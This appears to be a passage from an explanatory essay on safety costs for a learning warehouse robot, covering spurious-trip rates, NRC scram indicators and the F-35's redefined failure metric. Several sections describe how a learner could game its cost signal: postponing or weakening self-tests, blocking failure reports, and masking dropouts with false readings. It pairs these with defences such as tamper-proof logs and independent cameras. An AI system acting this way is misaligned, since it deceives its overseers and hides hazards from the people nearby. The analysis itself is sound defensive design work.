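Let λ be the rate at which one sensor falsely calls for a stop (here it is a failure rate again). If either of two sensors can stop the plant, the rate of needless stops is 2λ. If two of three must agree, one of the three has to fail first, which happens at a rate of 3λ. One of the other two then has to fail before somebody repairs the first. If a repair takes M hours, the chance of that is about 2λM, so the rate is about 6λ²M. Ye adds a term for causes that affect all the sensors at once:

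rate = 6(1 − β)²λ²M + βλ.

Suppose each sensor makes 10 false calls per million hours, repairs take 24 hours, and 5% of failures have a common cause. A single sensor stops the plant needlessly about once in 11 years, and a pair in which either can stop it does so about once in 6 years. Two-out-of-three voting reduces this to about once in 220 years. Common causes account for over 97% of those stops, so adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help. The designer would have to find out what the sensors share, such as a power supply or exposure to a low sun.

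If the plant also stops for every dangerous fault the tests detect, λ includes those faults, and better diagnostic coverage leads to more stops. For the proximity sensor, this adds only about nine stops a year in a fleet of 1,000 robots. A 1% dropout rate could cause up to ten stops per robot per episode, so a designer worried about needless stops should fix the dropouts first.

Ye explains that plants should limit needless trips because these trips reduce production, each restart is an opportunity for human error, and operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it. Lundteigen and Rausand add in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that shutdowns and restarts stress equipment, and that a false activation can itself be dangerous, as when an airbag inflates while somebody is driving.

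### What else the robot might learn

A charge for blind steps gives the robot a reason to avoid places where its sensor works badly. That is often sensible, but it can lead the robot to take more unsafe steps. Suppose the robot can cross a loading dock, where its sensor drops out for five steps on average, or take an equally fast detour through a busy aisle, where the sensor works but the robot spends three steps unsafely close to people. The average charge is 5 for the dock and 3 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. At its usual rate of 0.02 unsafe steps per step, the five blind steps would include only 0.1 unsafe steps on average, compared with three on the detour.

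There is little direct evidence of learners doing this, although it follows from how the software records cost. Lowering the charge at the dock would encourage the robot to do its blind driving there. It would be better to install a fixed camera there to supply the missing cost.

If the robot is charged a fixed amount for each failed self-test and can influence when tests run, it gains by postponing them, especially when the sensor seems to be failing. It might also weaken a test indirectly, for example by staying in empty aisles, where comparing two sensors reveals little.

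The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has debated a similar incentive. NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* describes an indicator that counts unplanned scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns), both automatic and manual, per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. In 2000, some industry representatives told the NRC that counting manual scrams could make operators less cautious in an event that called for a manual scram. The NRC piloted alternative indicators but concluded that they would be less effective and wouldn't reduce the risk of unintended consequences, so it kept the original count.

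In a vote recorded by the NRC (2000), one commissioner noted that the people who developed the indicators, including plant operators, hadn't expected a meaningful disincentive to shut down. So experienced people disagreed about how strong the incentive was, and none of this is evidence that an operator waited too long. The argument over definitions has continued. In NEI (2026), the nuclear industry's trade association complains that a related indicator for complicated scrams still needs more clarification than any other, with no corresponding benefit to safety. The industry has an interest in fewer indicators, but unclear rules are also a drawback of charging for faults.

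A separate clock should start the robot's self-tests, and the software should treat an overdue test as failed. The robot should incur no charge for requesting an extra test or stopping itself.

A third way to avoid a charge is to keep the fault out of the record. People can do this by changing what counts as a fault. In 2017, the F-35 programme office adopted a second measure of the time between critical failures that counted only failures that took at least eight hours to fix. This left out about three-quarters of them:

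| Aircraft | Hours between critical failures, all counted | Only those that took 8 hours or more to fix | Requirement for a mature fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A | 7.7 | 27.4 | 20 |
| F-35B | 4.6 | 17.2 | 12 |
| F-35C | 8.5 | 35.6 | 14 |

All three versions exceeded a requirement on the new count that none of them met on the old one. DOT&E objected that shorter repairs can also reduce the number of flights. The change doesn't prove that anyone tried to hide failures, because the programme office kept reporting the original measure too, and DOT&E thought the new one was presumably for modelling how many flights the aircraft could make. Still, a robotics team whose deliveries fall because of instrument charges would have a similar reason to loosen the self-test.

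A robot with access to its own software might delete or block a failure report. To prevent this, the self-test can send its result over a separate connection to a log that the robot can't change. It should report every pass as well as every failure, because otherwise a blocked failure report would look the same as a pass. People outside the robotics team should set the test's tolerance.

The most worrying possibility is that the robot replaces dropouts with false readings. In the earlier example, a charge made the robot switch from the loose connector to the pallet, and the hidden cost fell only from 10 to 9. Most of the evidence would also disappear from the log, because the tests rarely detect the pallet. Before the charge, an engineer could have seen ten gaps in the log and investigated.

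The remedy is a second source of cost data that the robot can't reach, such as the ceiling camera. If the warehouse has no such source, a high charge for dropouts may do more harm than a low charge or none.

### Stopping, withholding reward and inspecting

A designer has other ways to respond to a dropout. The robot could stop until the reading returns, lose the reward for any delivery during which it was blind, or wait for somebody to inspect it. Suppose an episode consists of ten deliveries of 100 steps each, and restarting after a stop takes 20 steps. Ten accidental blind steps then have these effects:

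| Response | Ten dropouts of one step | One dropout of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1 per blind step | 10 units of the safety budget | 10 units of the safety budget |
| Stop and restart | 210 steps | 30 steps |
| Withhold the reward for the delivery | 6 or 7 deliveries | Usually 1 delivery |
| Inspect after each dropout | 10 inspections | 1 inspection |

Only the charge has the same effect in both columns. The other responses are much more practical when dropouts are rare and long than when they are frequent and short.

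Stopping is usually the best response on a deployed robot, because a charge has no effect once the owner has fixed the policy, and stopping requires no judgement about whether the robot caused the dropout. But slowing down and moving to a safe place would be better where a sudden stop is itself dangerous, for instance if a vehicle is carrying an unstable load or blocking an emergency exit. Similarly, *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* notes that designing plants to shut down whenever a part fails or loses power is safe but can make them prone to needless stops, so designers should calculate how often to expect them.

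Withholding reward suits training on a real machine when somebody can check the blind period later. The software could hold back the reward until camera footage confirms that the robot kept its distance. Accidental dropouts then don't use up the safety budget, so the robot needn't drive more cautiously to make up for them. If nobody can check the footage, the rule favours short trips. With an independent 1% chance of a one-step dropout at each step, a 50-step delivery has a 61% chance of keeping its reward, while a 100-step delivery has only a 37% chance. Once a robot has lost its reward, it also gains nothing by being careful while blind.

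Inspection is best for faults the robot can't influence, since a person has to replace a worn part anyway. If alarms were as unreliable as the F-35's, inspectors would spend most of their time on faults that didn't exist. They could instead check a random sample of alarms, along with any dropouts that happened while people were nearby.

A charge is most useful when the robot learns on a real machine, can influence the fault and has no second instrument to supply the missing cost. In a simulator, the training software can record the true cost of every blind step, so ten hidden close steps cost 10 and ten blind steps in an empty aisle cost 0. Accidental dropouts add only about 0.2 per episode on average. The robot gains nothing by causing dropouts, and the budget stays the same. Recording the true cost is better than a charge, but it covers only the faults that the simulator includes.

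### Charging without blame

The case against charging for uncontrollable faults often starts from fairness. People generally object to punishing someone for an accident they couldn't have prevented, and charging a robot for a worn-out part seems similar. One reply is that adding 10 to the robot's recorded cost doesn't wrong it, because a learner needs only an incentive, not blame.

That reply deals with fairness, but it doesn't justify the charge. Charging for a fault the robot can't influence only adds noise and, under a fixed budget, makes the robot give up deliveries for reasons unrelated to how it drove. The owner then loses money and the customers wait longer.

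A better reason to charge for every dropout is that engineers often can't tell which ones the robot caused, and the robot could exploit an exemption for accidents. A blind step may also endanger someone even if the robot didn't cause it. But at the robot's usual rate, an accidental blind step has an expected harm of 0.02, so a charge of 1 is fifty times too high. That excess is acceptable as a precaution against an agent that chooses when to be blind, but it is wasteful if the engineers know that a bad batch of sensors caused the dropouts.

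Running the robot under several policies can help engineers tell whether its behaviour affects sensor dropouts. If the sensor drops out on about ten steps per episode whether the robot drives fast, slowly or on random routes, its driving probably has little influence, and the dropouts are a maintenance problem. If the number varies from 4 to 16 across policies, the robot has some control, and a charge could reduce the dropouts. Dietterich and colleagues developed methods that automatically search recorded data for influences the agent can't control, and removing those influences significantly sped up learning in some of their tests. However, comparing policies covers only the behaviour engineers have tried, and a robot in training may later find a new way to cause dropouts.
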